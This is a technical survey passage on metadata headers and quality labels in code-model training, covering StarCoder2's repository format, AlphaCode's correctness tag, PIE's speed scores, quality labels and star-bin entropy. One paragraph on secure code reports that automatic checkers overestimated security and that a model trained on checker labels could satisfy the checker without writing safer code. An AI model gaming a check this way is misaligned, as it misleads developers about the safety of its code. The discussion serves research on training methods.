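Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, trained mostly on code from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive. StarCoder's training text joined unrelated files. In StarCoder2's, each example is a whole repository, with the files in random order. With square brackets again standing for angle brackets, the template with metadata looks like this:

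```
[repo_name]acme/textkit[file_sep]src/textkit/slug.py
(code of the first file)[file_sep]src/textkit/pages.py
(code of the second file) ...
```

The other template has only the separators:

```
[file_sep](code of the first file)[file_sep](code of the second file) ...
```

A special token marks the end of each repository, with or without metadata. BigCode included the repository name and file paths with a probability of 50%, again so that the model could work without them. The choice apparently applied to a whole repository at once, so the model saw either the name and all the paths or none of them. In StarCoder's training data, a repository name and a file name appeared together on only 4% of files.

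A path without a repository name, like the one in StarCoder's HumanEval prompt, fits neither template. StarCoder2 was probably trained on many such paths anyway. Most of its training used windows of 4,096 tokens, and if BigCode cut longer repositories into consecutive pieces, only the first piece of each contained the name.

The format of fill-in-the-middle prompts also changed. In StarCoder the metadata header came before the rearranged code, but in StarCoder2 the path counts as part of the file, so it comes after the marker that opens the prefix (the code before the gap).

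In their account of the new format, Lozhkov and colleagues do not explain why they dropped the star label. They did have the star counts, and among near-duplicate files they preferred the copy from a repository with more stars and forks.

### What a path adds when other files are in view

Here is an invented repository with two files:

```
[repo_name]acme/textkit[file_sep]src/textkit/slug.py
def slugify(title):
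    return "-".join(title.lower().split())
[file_sep]src/textkit/pages.py
from textkit.slug import slugify

def page_url(title):
    return "/pages/" + slugify(title)
```

The path helps most with the import line. The first file's code contains the function's name, "slugify", but not its module's name, so without the path the model would have to guess whether to import from "textkit.slug", "textkit.text" or "textkit.utils". The path matters less for the last line, because the function's code shows that it takes one title and returns text without a slash.

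The separator is useful even without paths. Code can use "slugify" directly later in the file that defines it, but code in a new file has to import it first. A model that didn't detect the boundary between the files would tend to leave the import out.

If the random order had put "pages.py" first, the model would have had to write the import without seeing the function. But when it reached the path "src/textkit/slug.py", it could have inferred that this file should define a "slugify" function that takes one argument. Random order therefore gives the model practice both in using existing functions and in writing functions that other files already call.

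Its drawback is that the file a model needs is often out of reach. Suppose that a repository has n files and the model can look back over the previous k. The chance that one particular file lies within reach of another is:

(kn − k(k + 1)/2) / (n(n − 1))

If 20 files of 1,000 tokens each are placed in random order, a window of 4,096 tokens has room for three files before the current one, and the chance that a particular needed file is among them is 14%. StarCoder2 trained on a further 200 billion tokens in windows of 16,384, which have room for 15 earlier files and raise the chance to 47%. The chance can't exceed 50% with any window size, because the needed file comes after the current one half the time.

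BigCode treated notebooks similarly, putting the dataset's title and description in front of 42% of the notebooks from Kaggle, a data science site. For some, it also added the dataset's column names and four sample rows. The notebook's author would have known these facts before writing any code, and without them a model has to make up column names.

### Votes and merges after the content

StarCoder2's training data still contain signs of approval, but only after the content they describe. In the text from Stack Overflow, each answer ends with its number of upvotes, followed by the words "selected answer" if it was selected. The model therefore learns to write an answer without the vote count as input and then to predict the count, as InCoder did when a label was in the closing tag.

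A user can't prompt for a popular answer in this format, because each vote count comes after the answer it describes. If another answer follows, the count just before it still belongs to the previous answer. BigCode also shuffled the answers, so an answer's position doesn't indicate its score. As with InCoder's star label, a user could still rank finished answers by the vote counts the model predicts for them.

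Pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project, follow the same pattern. The title, description, files, changes and discussion come first. Reviewers' verdicts appear between one version of a change and the next. If the request was closed, the text ends with that status and whether the project merged the changes. The model can't learn much about rejection from this ending, because BigCode had removed every pull request that was neither approved nor merged.

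Pull requests make up only 2.1% of the distinct tokens in the largest model's data, and Stack Overflow 1.1%.

Lozhkov and colleagues included a vote count in one of two prompts they tested on HumanEvalFix, a benchmark in which a model repairs functions that contain a subtle bug. One prompt gave only the instruction. The other imitated an online discussion, in which a question with the buggy function ended in "Upvotes: 100", followed by a reply that began with "Sure, here is the fixed code" and the first lines of the function. The table gives pass@1 for the 15-billion-parameter model in percent.

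| Language | Plain instruction | Discussion with "Upvotes: 100" |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 9.7 | 48.6 |
| JavaScript | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| Java | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Go | 36.3 | 48.5 |
| C++ | 25.6 | 20.7 |
| Rust | 15.4 | 24.2 |
| Average | 22.0 | 38.7 |

StarCoder2's gain of 16.7 points cannot be credited to the hundred upvotes alone, because the whole prompt changed along with them. StarCoderBase's average rose by 14.6 points, from 12.1% to 26.7%, when its prompt imitated a commit and included no votes. The similar size of the two gains suggests that a familiar format accounts for most of the improvement. The vote count was also in an unfamiliar place, since the training text gave votes for answers but not for questions. Running the same prompt with "Upvotes: 0" would have isolated the effect of the vote count, but the paper reports no such run.

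### Experiments on grouping files

StarCoder2 does better than StarCoderBase on tests that require code from other files. On RepoBench, where a model predicts the next line of a file in a real repository, the 15-billion-parameter version got 37.0% of the Python lines exactly right, compared with 33.5% for StarCoderBase. Lozhkov and colleagues think training on whole repositories probably contributed to such gains, but StarCoder2 also had four times as much distinct data, more training and room for longer prompts. The RepoBench prompts didn't use StarCoder2's special tokens, so the results don't show whether its header format helps.

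*Arctic-SnowCoder* (Wei, Han and Samdani, 2024) provides a more controlled comparison of two ways to group files for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One kept each repository together, so a training example could mix Python with JavaScript or SQL. The other separated files by language, then grouped them by repository. Both put the files within each group in random order.

Separating the languages raised the HumanEval score from 12.8% to 17.1%, a difference of seven problems, and the MBPP score from 30.7% to 33.9%. Neighbouring files in training can apparently matter even for short exercises that involve no other files, perhaps because a model learns Python better from a Python file when the code before it is also Python.

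I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gain, though.

The paper gives two scores for what seems to be the same model on a stricter version of HumanEval, 15.9% in one place and 14.0% in another. Wei and colleagues also didn't train a model on ungrouped files, so their experiment can't show whether grouping by repository is better than not grouping at all.

Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, included ungrouped files. They trained OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter model further to extend its context window from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. In each run, they put different material before the file the model was learning to complete. Every file, including the one to complete, began with a separator token and a comment giving its name.

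All the models then took the same test. Each had to write the next line of a Python file, with the files closest to it in the folder tree placed before it. The scores below count only exact matches, on lines that use something declared elsewhere in the project.

| Material before the file in training | Correct lines (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.0 |
| Nothing | 45.2 |
| Random tokens | 44.5 |
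| Random files from the repository | 48.1 |
| The most distant Python files | 47.9 |
| The closest Python files | 48.8 |

Most of the gain came from adapting the model to longer input, which changed how it represents token positions. Training on single files was enough for this adaptation. Including other files from the repository added roughly three more points, and their selection and order made little difference.

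The choice of files mattered far more when the model was in use. The model trained with random files got 26.2% of these lines right when it was given only the current file, 29.8% with random files from the repository and 48.1% with the closest ones. Paths were valuable here because the software used them to choose which files to give the model.

All of these runs included the file names, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on them helped the model. Neither does Wei and colleagues' comparison, which varied only the grouping.

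### From DeepSeek-Coder to the models of 2026

Other developers kept whole repositories but dropped the random order. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-Coder, a family of open models from late 2023, ordered files by their imports. In the two-file example, "slug.py" would then always come before "pages.py". With this order, a definition more often comes before the code that needs it, but the model gets less practice in writing a function that other files already use.

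The amount of such data also grew. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 300 billion tokens of repository data, and their successor, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on 600 billion tokens in 370 programming languages. More data may not have been necessary for completing single lines. On Sapronov and Glukhov's test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 48.5%, while their OpenCoder model scored 48.8% after training on about one billion additional tokens.

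For *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance joined files in order of their dependencies for languages such as Python, Java and C, and in random order for HTML, SQL and Shell. It split very large repositories, such as the machine learning library PyTorch, into several connected groups of files. The report mentions no header with names or paths for this data.

The most detailed recent account is by Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA (October 2026). It describes midtraining, a stage between a model's general training and its final training as an assistant or agent. Whole repositories make up 20% of the text, in windows of 256,000 tokens, about 60 times as long as the windows used for most of StarCoder2's training.

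The recipe keeps only repositories in which at least 20% of the code files import another file from the same repository. The threshold is 10% for Ruby because a common framework loads files without visible imports. This filter removes many collections of unrelated scripts and exercises, which could teach a model little about how files work together.

Each remaining repository starts with its README, followed by its code files, ordered by their imports to keep related files close together. Every file has a header with the repository's name and the file's path. NVIDIA masked these headers from the loss, so the model gets them as input but isn't trained to predict them. StarCoder2's training data, by contrast, gave the name only once per repository and left out all the metadata half the time.

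Singhal and colleagues also compared this order with an alphabetical one. Stronger models predicted the code better when the files followed the imports, while weaker models predicted it worse. They suggest that the weaker models had not yet learned to use the connections between files. This is plausible, but the comparison measured how well existing models predict the text, so it doesn't show that training on either order produces a better model.

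Singhal and colleagues report no test without the headers. The closest result is for a model midtrained on 100 billion tokens of the mixture without recordings of agents at work. After identical final training, it solved 60.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 59.7% for the model that had skipped midtraining. With the recordings included, the score was 63.5%. The paper warns that differences of one or two points may be noise, so this benchmark shows no clear effect from the repositories, pull requests and other natural data by themselves, let alone from the headers.

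NVIDIA's recipe still uses stars and approval, but as filters. Pull requests make up 41% of the text, and the recipe includes only merged ones from repositories with at least ten stars. StarCoder2 instead learned to predict whether a pull request was merged.

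## AlphaCode and PIE: labels for correctness, difficulty and speed

Researchers have tested labels that come from running or judging each program, rather than from its repository's stars. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, used labels for correctness and difficulty. PIE, a 2023 project on making slow programs faster, used scores for speed. In 2026 a group at NVIDIA tried five quality labels on the same model and found that asking for the top label usually did not give the best results.

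### AlphaCode's correctness tag

In a programming contest, participants read a long problem description and submit programs, which the contest site runs on hidden tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained models on GitHub code, then fine-tuned them on 13,328 contest problems. Each problem had more than 900 human submissions on average, a little over a third of them correct.

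Throwing away the incorrect submissions would have meant losing most of this data, but training on them without any mark could have taught the model to write wrong programs. The researchers therefore kept them and put a header above each problem description:

```
RATING: 1500
TAGS: greedy,math
LANGUAGE IS python3
CORRECT SOLUTION
(problem description)
```

For a failed submission, the fourth line was "INCORRECT SOLUTION". When AlphaCode solved new problems, the header always asked for a correct solution.

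The main measure was 10@k, the share of problems solved when the system generates k programs but may submit only ten. AlphaCode chose its ten with the help of the example tests in the problem description, which contestants can also see. Pass@k does not limit submissions, so a correct program counts even if the system would not have picked it.

The table shows how the correctness tag affects 10@k, in percent, for models with about one billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned at least three models for each setting.

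| Programs per problem (k) | Without the tag | With the tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| 100,000 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4 | 23.2 |

The gain is clear for the two smaller values of k. For the two larger values, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and a gain of 0.9 points equals about one of the 117 test problems.

Interpolation between the scores without the tag suggests that a model would need about 3,600 programs per problem to reach the 10.6% that the tagged model reached with 1,000. At 100,000 programs, the tag helped only about as much as doubling the number of programs. The tag matters less when the system can generate a huge number of programs and discard the failures, because extra attempts can make up for each one being less likely to work.

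However, the tag may not account for all of the improvement. Li, Choi and colleagues also trained the model to predict whether each submission was correct, and their ablation adds the tag and this second task together.

The tag also didn't make AlphaCode good at contest problems. Even though the tag in the header was always set to "correct", an average of only 0.59% of the one-billion-parameter model's programs passed the example tests.

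### Asking for an incorrect solution

In another test, the researchers kept the same models and changed only the tag in the prompt. Asking for an incorrect solution lowered 10@k but not pass@k. Removing the tag lowered both, but not significantly. The researchers show these effects in a chart and don't give their sizes in the text.

The model solved as many problems by pass@k when prompted for incorrect programs as when prompted for correct ones. Li, Choi and colleagues suggest that the "incorrect" tag produced more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones. This is plausible because contestants usually try their programs on the examples before submitting them, so the incorrect submissions in the training data are often nearly correct.

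In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 programs are correct under either tag. With the "correct" tag, 10 programs pass the example tests, so AlphaCode submits all of them and solves the problem. With the "incorrect" tag, 50 pass, and AlphaCode submits 10 chosen at random, which include a correct one only 69% of the time. The problem counts as solved under pass@k in both cases.

The result for the missing tag is harder to interpret. Every submission in fine-tuning had one tag or the other, so a prompt with neither differed from the fine-tuning data. The small drop could come from that difference in format rather than from the loss of the word "correct".

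### Difficulty ratings and algorithm tags

The other labels describe the problem rather than the quality of the program. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied the test problems, rates each problem's difficulty from 800 to 3500 and tags it with techniques useful for solving it. It publishes these ratings and tags only after a contest, so AlphaCode used random ones in its prompts.

Asking for an easy rating generally worked better than asking for a hard one, although Li, Choi and colleagues warn that easy ratings may lead to slower programs. A random rating did about as well as any fixed rating. The best rating also depended on the problem, with high ratings doing more harm on easy problems and relatively better on hard ones. A label associated with sophisticated code can evidently be a poor choice for a simple task, so there is reason to be careful with "1000+" on a beginner's exercise.

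The technique tags visibly steered the model. For one problem with a simple number theory solution, the researchers generated programs with the tag "number theory" and with the tag "brute force". The "number theory" tag led to 29 correct programs, compared with 9 for "brute force". It also led to a direct formula without a search loop 12 times, compared with 3.

Across all problems, though, true tags worked no better than random tags chosen anew for each program. With 1,024 programs per problem, the one-billion-parameter model solved 13.3% of the problems with true tags, 13.5% with new random tags for each program, and 11.9% when all the programs for a problem shared one random set. Varying the tags apparently helped as much as making them accurate, at least for a system that tries many programs and keeps the ones that pass.

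### PIE's speed scores

In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trained models to rewrite slow C++ programs as faster ones. They collected 77,967 pairs of correct contest submissions. The same person wrote both programs in a pair, and the faster one had to cut the running time by more than 10%.

When the researchers timed 500 pairs of identical programs on ordinary hardware, the second program seemed 1.12 times as fast on average, and the most extreme 5% of pairs had an apparent speedup of 1.91. To measure speed reliably, they therefore ran everything in a processor simulator that gives the same time on every run.

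Each faster program got a score for its rank among all solutions to the same problem. The fastest 10% got "10/10", the next 10% got "9/10", and so on. The score appeared both in the request and just before the answer:

```
(request to optimize the program to score 7/10)
(slow program)
Optimized version with score 7/10:
(fast program)
```

At test time, the prompt always specified a score of 10/10. The table compares CodeLlama, Meta's family of open code models, after training on the full set of pairs with and without scores. "Best of eight" means the fastest correct program out of eight attempts. A wrong or slower program counts as a speedup of 1 in the average, since the user could keep the original.

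| Model and attempts | Correct and at least 10% faster (%) | Average speedup | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, one attempt | 9.2 → 25.2 | 1.31 → 2.45 | 55.2 → 34.8 |
| 13 billion, one attempt | 12.8 → 32.0 | 1.52 → 2.95 | 55.4 → 38.6 |
| 7 billion, best of eight | 35.6 → 57.0 | 2.21 → 4.86 | 74.0 → 63.9 |
| 13 billion, best of eight | 43.8 → 66.6 | 2.71 → 5.65 | 75.5 → 71.0 |

These effects are much larger than AlphaCode's. The scores more than doubled the share of programs that were both correct and faster on the first attempt, but the share of correct programs fell by 17 to 20 percentage points.

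The fall in correctness is less serious than it looks, because a model could be correct every time by copying the slow program unchanged. Among the correct programs that the 13-billion-parameter model wrote on its first attempt, the share that were at least 10% faster rose from 23% without scores to 83% with them. Still, more than 60% of its first attempts were wrong, so the method is practical only for someone with good tests.

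Shypula and colleagues think that asking for 10/10 leaves the model with too few ways to optimize a program. To test this, they took six attempts per program from the smaller model. When they asked for 10/10 in all six, at least one attempt was correct for 59.95% of programs. When they asked for 10/10, 9/10 and 8/10 twice each, the share rose to 64.36%. The result fits their explanation, but mixing the labels also made the attempts more varied, so it doesn't show that a single attempt at 8/10 is more likely to be correct. They also don't report how fast the programs from the mixed set ran.

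PIE also allows a rough comparison between labeling and filtering. The researchers made a small training set of the 4,085 pairs with the largest speedups, allowing at most four per problem. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on this set got 85.1% of programs right within eight attempts, with an average speedup of 3.43 times. Training on all the data with scores gave faster code that was correct less often. The two models also trained for different lengths of time, which could also have affected the results.

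### Why these labels are easier to test than stars

Unlike a star count, a correctness tag or speed score comes from running the program it describes and directly measures a quality the user wants.

AlphaCode's training data also had correct and incorrect programs for the same problems, so the label "correct" didn't indicate web development or a large project the way a high star count might. Python submissions were correct more often than C++ ones, but the header gave the language on a separate line.

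Changing the tag given to an already trained model showed the effect of the tag itself. PIE compared training with scores to training without them, but didn't test the same model with a low score or no score, so its comparison can't separate the effect of training with scores from the effect of asking for 10/10.

It is harder to say how far the results apply to StarCoder. Both projects attached labels during fine-tuning on contest problems, and the test prompts had the same format as the training data. In StarCoder's training data, a minority of miscellaneous files had star labels, and a typical request looks quite different from those files. Current models also surpassed the ones in both projects long ago, so a label may help them less.

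### Five quality labels on one model

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used labels in general training rather than in fine-tuning on contest problems. A language model rated each document from 1 to 5, taking into account its writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. The researchers put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of the document.

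They started with a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens. In one experiment they trained it further on a code dataset. In another they used a broad mixture of text and labeled only two collections of math and code, which made up about 22% of it. The table gives pass@1, in percent, by the label in the prompt. The first row is for a separate model trained on the same data without labels.

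| Label in the prompt | HumanEval, code data | MBPP, code data | HumanEval, mixture | MBPP, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 35.6 | 49.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 |
| None | 37.5 | 40.1 | 37.3 | 52.1 |
| Low | 38.5 | 58.5 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| Medium-low | 44.8 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 61.5 |
| Medium | 42.0 | 59.6 | 46.8 | 61.3 |
| Medium-high | 43.2 | 56.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| High | 36.0 | 50.3 | 42.8 | 59.4 |

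"High" was never the best label for code. On the code data it did worse than "low" on both benchmarks. With 20 programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, random sampling adds a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points to the difference between two scores, so it can't explain the 8.8-point gap between "medium-low" and "high".

In the MBPP scores for the mixture, "low" beat no label by 9.4 points and "high" beat no label by 7.3. Testing only one label can therefore be misleading, since the gain from "high" alone would look like good evidence for asking for high quality.

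Training with labels helped little when the prompt contained no label. On the mixture, the labeled model then scored almost the same as the model trained without labels. On the code data, it scored slightly higher on HumanEval and much lower on MBPP. The benefit came from putting a suitable label in the prompt. The researchers found the best label by trying all of them on the benchmarks, so a new user should expect somewhat smaller gains.

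Cui and colleagues suggest several reasons why the top label did badly. Only about 3.5% of the code dataset had it, and those files tended to be formulaic. The rating criteria were meant for general text, so the judge may have rated code highly just for being conventional. On MBPP, programs written under "high" averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 under "medium-low", and 11.7% of them failed because they imported unavailable libraries, compared with 4.1% under "medium-low".

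Much of the gain from the better labels on HumanEval seems to come from avoiding undefined names rather than from solving problems better. Without a label, 14.7% of programs failed because they used a name they hadn't defined, compared with 3.1% with "medium-low". Among programs that either passed or gave a wrong answer, the pass rate was 47% without a label and 50% with "medium-low". StarCoder's file-name prompt likely had a similar effect on blank solutions.

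A label can also lower a benchmark score by changing the style of the code. On the original version of MBPP, asking the mixture-trained model for "high" quality cut its score from 49.6% to 21.8%. The model used more descriptive function names, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" instead of "find_Volume", so the tests couldn't find the functions. When it used the expected name, 53.9% of its programs passed, compared with 50.3% without a label. The researchers then added the function's first line to the prompts, and the MBPP scores in the table come from that version.

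They also tried written critiques as labels, such as a sentence praising a program's precision and depth. On the mixture, this raised the HumanEval score to 54.9%. But the model trained without labels also improved, from 37.2% to 46.0%, when prompted with the best of 50 critiques. The wording of the prompt alone could therefore produce about half of the total gain.

The HumanEval gains persisted in a stronger, 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens. Further training with labels gave a HumanEval score 10.3 points higher than the same training without them, but an MBPP score 4.7 points lower.

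### Labels for secure code

Such labels are useful for security because insecure code often passes ordinary tests. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) introduced SVEN, which learns one prefix for secure code and another for unsafe code. The prefixes are lists of numbers fed to the model rather than words, and the model's weights stay fixed. According to its developers, SVEN gave strong control over the code's security while largely preserving the model's ability to write working programs.

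*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) later tested SVEN and two other methods for security and function together. Automatic checkers overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure programs didn't work. With prompts designed to defeat the defenses, only 3% to 17% of programs were both secure and functional. Training on labels from such a checker could teach a model to satisfy the checker without making its code much safer.

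Newer methods have improved on SVEN. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, report that their method produced secure and correct code 11.9% more often, on average, than strong alternatives including SVEN. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt and lets a developer adjust the strength of the change without further training.

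Developers can also use quality measurements to train a model without giving users a label to choose. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, reward a model when its programs pass both unit tests and automatic checks for security and maintainability. *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025) instead uses pairs of programs, one that violates a quality rule and one that follows it, and gives extra weight to the tokens that differ. This keeps most of the training signal from going to code that is the same in both versions, whereas a label at the top of a file doesn't show which lines it is based on.

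## Choosing the fields, the bins and the rate of omission

Training a code model with metadata headers requires choosing the fields, the width of any bins, the position of the header, how often to omit it, and whether the model should learn to predict it. The table compares five designs. The two from 2026 are NVIDIA's midtraining recipe and *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun's report on its general language model of the same name.

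| Design | Fields | Star bins | Position | Omission | Header counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | File name, extension, site, stars | Six, by rank | Before or after the file, by a coin toss for each field | None, but a field after the file can't influence the code | Yes |
| StarCoder | Repository name, file name, stars | Five, with fixed limits | Before the file | Each field shown with 20% probability, independently | Presumably |
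| StarCoder2 | Repository name, file paths | None | Name before the repository, path before each file | All fields shown or none, 50% each | Presumably |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Content type, language, domain, source | None | Before the text | No rule reported | For the first 3.8 trillion tokens |
| NVIDIA's recipe | Repository name, file path | None | Before each file | No rule reported | No |

"Presumably" means that the paper describes no exception for headers, so the model probably learned to predict them like any other text.

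The choice of fields depends partly on what a user can supply. A programmer starting a new file can truthfully give its path, language and project name. But a new project has no stars, so a header of "1000+" stars is false, and the model has to combine it with a task that may never have appeared in a repository with that many stars.

Developers also have to choose the fields early. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a team must restart training from scratch if it later wants to steer by a different field. That seems too strong for simple labels, since AlphaCode and PIE added theirs during fine-tuning. But a weak signal like stars probably needs many examples, and a label that does is much easier to include from the start.

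### Omission and the training loss

Random omission lets one network learn to write code both with and without a header. Let S be the set of fields shown for a file, P(S) the probability of showing exactly those fields, and m_S the resulting header. Leaving aside the loss on the header itself, training minimizes:

L = Σ P(S) × E[−log p(code | m_S)]

Here p is the model's probability, and E is the average over training files. If the star label m is the only field and appears with probability r, there are just two terms:

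L = r × E[−log p(code | m)] + (1 − r) × E[−log p(code)]

The first term is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies among files with that label, and the second when they match the frequencies among all files. The two don't conflict, because the network's output can depend on whether its input starts with a label. With enough capacity and training, it would learn both p(code | m) and p(code) for any r between 0 and 1.

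This works only if the omission is random. Suppose developers labeled every file that had a star count, and the unlabeled files came mostly from another hosting site. Given a prompt without a label, the model would then produce code typical of that site rather than average code.

r matters because training is finite. A low r gives the model few examples for learning the labels, and a high r gives it little training on files without them. StarCoderBase trained on a trillion tokens, so about 200 billion were in files with a star label, assuming that whether a file had a label was unrelated to its length.

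The share of text without metadata can apparently be small. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages and omitted the metadata only 10% of the time. When tested with an empty header (an opening and a closing marker), the models did about as well as one trained without any metadata, or slightly better. Much of what a model learns from text with a header evidently carries over to text without one.

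### Independent, joint and final-phase omission

If a designer shows each of three fields independently with probability r, a fraction r³ of files will have the full header and (1 − r)³ will have none. StarCoder's r of 20% gives many files without a header but very few with all three fields. For 20% of files to have a full header, r would have to be about 58%, and then only 7% would have no header. StarCoder2 avoids this trade-off by showing all its fields or none, with equal probability. But a header with only some of the fields, which a user may well want to write, then doesn't fit the training format.

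Joint omission would work badly for a star label because the repository's name would always appear with the label and make it largely redundant. With StarCoder's independent omission, 80% of the files with a star label had no repository name, so the model was more likely to learn what the label means.

A third option is to train with metadata first and remove it for a final phase, to prepare the model for input without metadata just before people start using it. Fan and colleagues describe this "cool-down" as part of MeCo, an earlier method that puts a web page's address in front of its text.

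During the cool-down r is zero, so nothing in the loss trains the model to retain what the labels mean, and it could forget them, particularly weak ones. Some control evidently survives, since Castillo and colleagues credit MeCo with steering the finished model as well as with more efficient training. Still, a cool-down makes most sense for developers who want a better model for use without headers, and random omission for those whose users will supply headers.

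### An upper limit on what a star bin can add

The limit of 2.32 bits for StarCoder's five bins follows from Bayes' rule, under which a label for bin b can raise a file's probability by at most a factor of 1 / p(b). Taking logarithms gives the most that the label can save on that file, in bits:

[−log₂ p(code)] − [−log₂ p(code | b)] ≤ log₂(1 / p(b))

Averaging the right side over all files gives the entropy of the label:

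H(bin) = Σ p(b) × log₂(1 / p(b))

With five bins, the entropy reaches 2.32 bits only if each bin holds a fifth of the files. StarCoder's labels probably had less. In SantaCoder's data, more than 40% of files came from repositories without stars, and if StarCoder's data were similar, the limit would be 2.17 bits. For InCoder's six bins, if files were spread over them like repositories, the entropy is:

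0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.0625 × 4 + 2 × 0.03125 × 5 ≈ 1.94 bits

InCoder's labels therefore carry less information than five equally full bins would, although there are six of them.

The actual saving is usually smaller still. Castillo and colleagues give the exact expression for a label F, the earlier text C and the text to predict Y:

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

The left side is the drop in the lowest achievable loss, and the right side is the information the label shares with the upcoming text beyond what the earlier text provides. If a repository's code gave no clue to its popularity, this shared information would be zero, and a popularity label would not lower the loss however many bins it had. The shared information also shrinks as a file goes on, because the earlier code may already reveal what kind of project the file belongs to.

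### Why perplexity is a poor test of steering

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is 2 to the power of the average loss per token in bits. For a file of 1,000 tokens with a loss of one bit per token, saving 2.32 bits in total lowers the perplexity only from 2 to 1.997, a change that a researcher could easily dismiss.

A star label can change a model's output substantially while barely lowering its average loss. In the invented example from the beginning, the label for over 1,000 stars more than doubles the chance of a careful function. But only 1.4% of files carry that label, and knowing whether a file has it lowers the loss on this choice by less than 0.003 bits, averaged over all files. Testing whether a star label steers a model therefore requires comparing the code the model writes under different labels.

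Some kinds of metadata lower perplexity. In *MAPLE* (2026), a model trained with metadata about where texts came from had lower perplexity on 1,000 held-out documents than one trained without it. The place an article comes from may help predict many of its words, such as the names of politicians and cities. Web addresses can help even more directly, because a model can copy words from the address when predicting the text. Of the metadata Fan and colleagues tested, only addresses visibly sped up the fall in training loss, which they attribute to copying. File paths probably have a similar effect in code, where a module's name often reappears in the file.

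### How many bins?

Narrower bins let a label carry more information, but they leave fewer examples of each label. If 5% of StarCoder's 12.87 million Python files came from repositories with over 1,000 stars, and a fifth of those files were given a star label, about 129,000 had the "1000+" label. Splitting that bin into ten would leave an average of 13,000 each. Very narrow bins also let the model recognize a particular project by its star count, which StarCoder's developers wanted to avoid.

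Maximizing entropy would also be a mistake. It would favor equally full bins, so most of the divisions would fall among repositories with few stars. We can infer little about code from the difference between two stars and four, and all the repositories with hundreds or thousands of stars might share one label.

There is some evidence that finer labels help with web text. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, each with one kind of metadata in front. They report the average score on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and language understanding after 100 billion tokens:

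| Metadata in front of the text | Possible values | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
| Full web address | Unlimited | 47.7 |
| Quality score, coarse | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, fine | About 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | Unlimited | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same five for every page | 1 | 47.1 |

The quality scores came from a model that rated each page's educational value. The coarse version rounded the rating to 3, 4 or 5, while the fine version kept one decimal place. For topic and format, the coarse version used 24 categories each, and the fine version used descriptions written by a language model.

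Models trained with web addresses or fine quality scores needed 60 billion tokens to reach the score that ordinary training reached with 100 billion, and those trained with fine topic and format labels needed 80 billion. The coarse labels gave no noticeable speedup. These reductions in tokens look larger than the score differences in the table because scores rise slowly late in training, so a gain of half a point can be equivalent to tens of billions of tokens.

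Fan and colleagues conclude that fine detail makes metadata useful, but their comparison supports finer labels only within the same kind of metadata. The coarse topic and format labels had 576 possible values and could carry up to 9.2 bits, about twice as much as the fine quality scores. They still gave no benefit, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation.

The blank tokens are a more serious problem for this conclusion. They were the same for every page, so their entropy was zero, but they raised the average by 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the fine quality scores. Much of the gain from fine labels might therefore not depend on the information in them. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to the blank tokens varied with the quality of the page, and suggest that the model used them to track quality by itself. The gap between coarse and fine labels is also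 less certain than it looks, because Fan and colleagues apparently ran the coarse labels only once, but ran the blank tokens and all the labels that beat ordinary training three times with different random seeds.

Combining the URL with the fine quality score didn't help either, since the model learned faster at first but ended up about level with ordinary training. Within the URL, the website's name alone gave 47.2% and the rest gave 46.9%, so the two parts seem to complement each other. A repository name and a file path divide information in a similar way, which is a mild argument for keeping both.

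We can only infer how these results apply to stars, because none of the tested fields was a popularity count and the text was web pages, not code. Five bins of star counts hold about as little information as the coarse quality scores, so they might do little for a model's general ability. A finer star count would differ from a finer quality score because it would mostly give more information about which repository a file came from, while the quality scores describe the page itself.

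The tests also used empty headers, so they measure whether training with metadata makes a better model, not whether a high label improves its output. Coarse labels can still steer a model's output. The five quality labels that Cui and colleagues tested had large effects when included in the prompt, but did little for prompts without a label.

### Labels after the text

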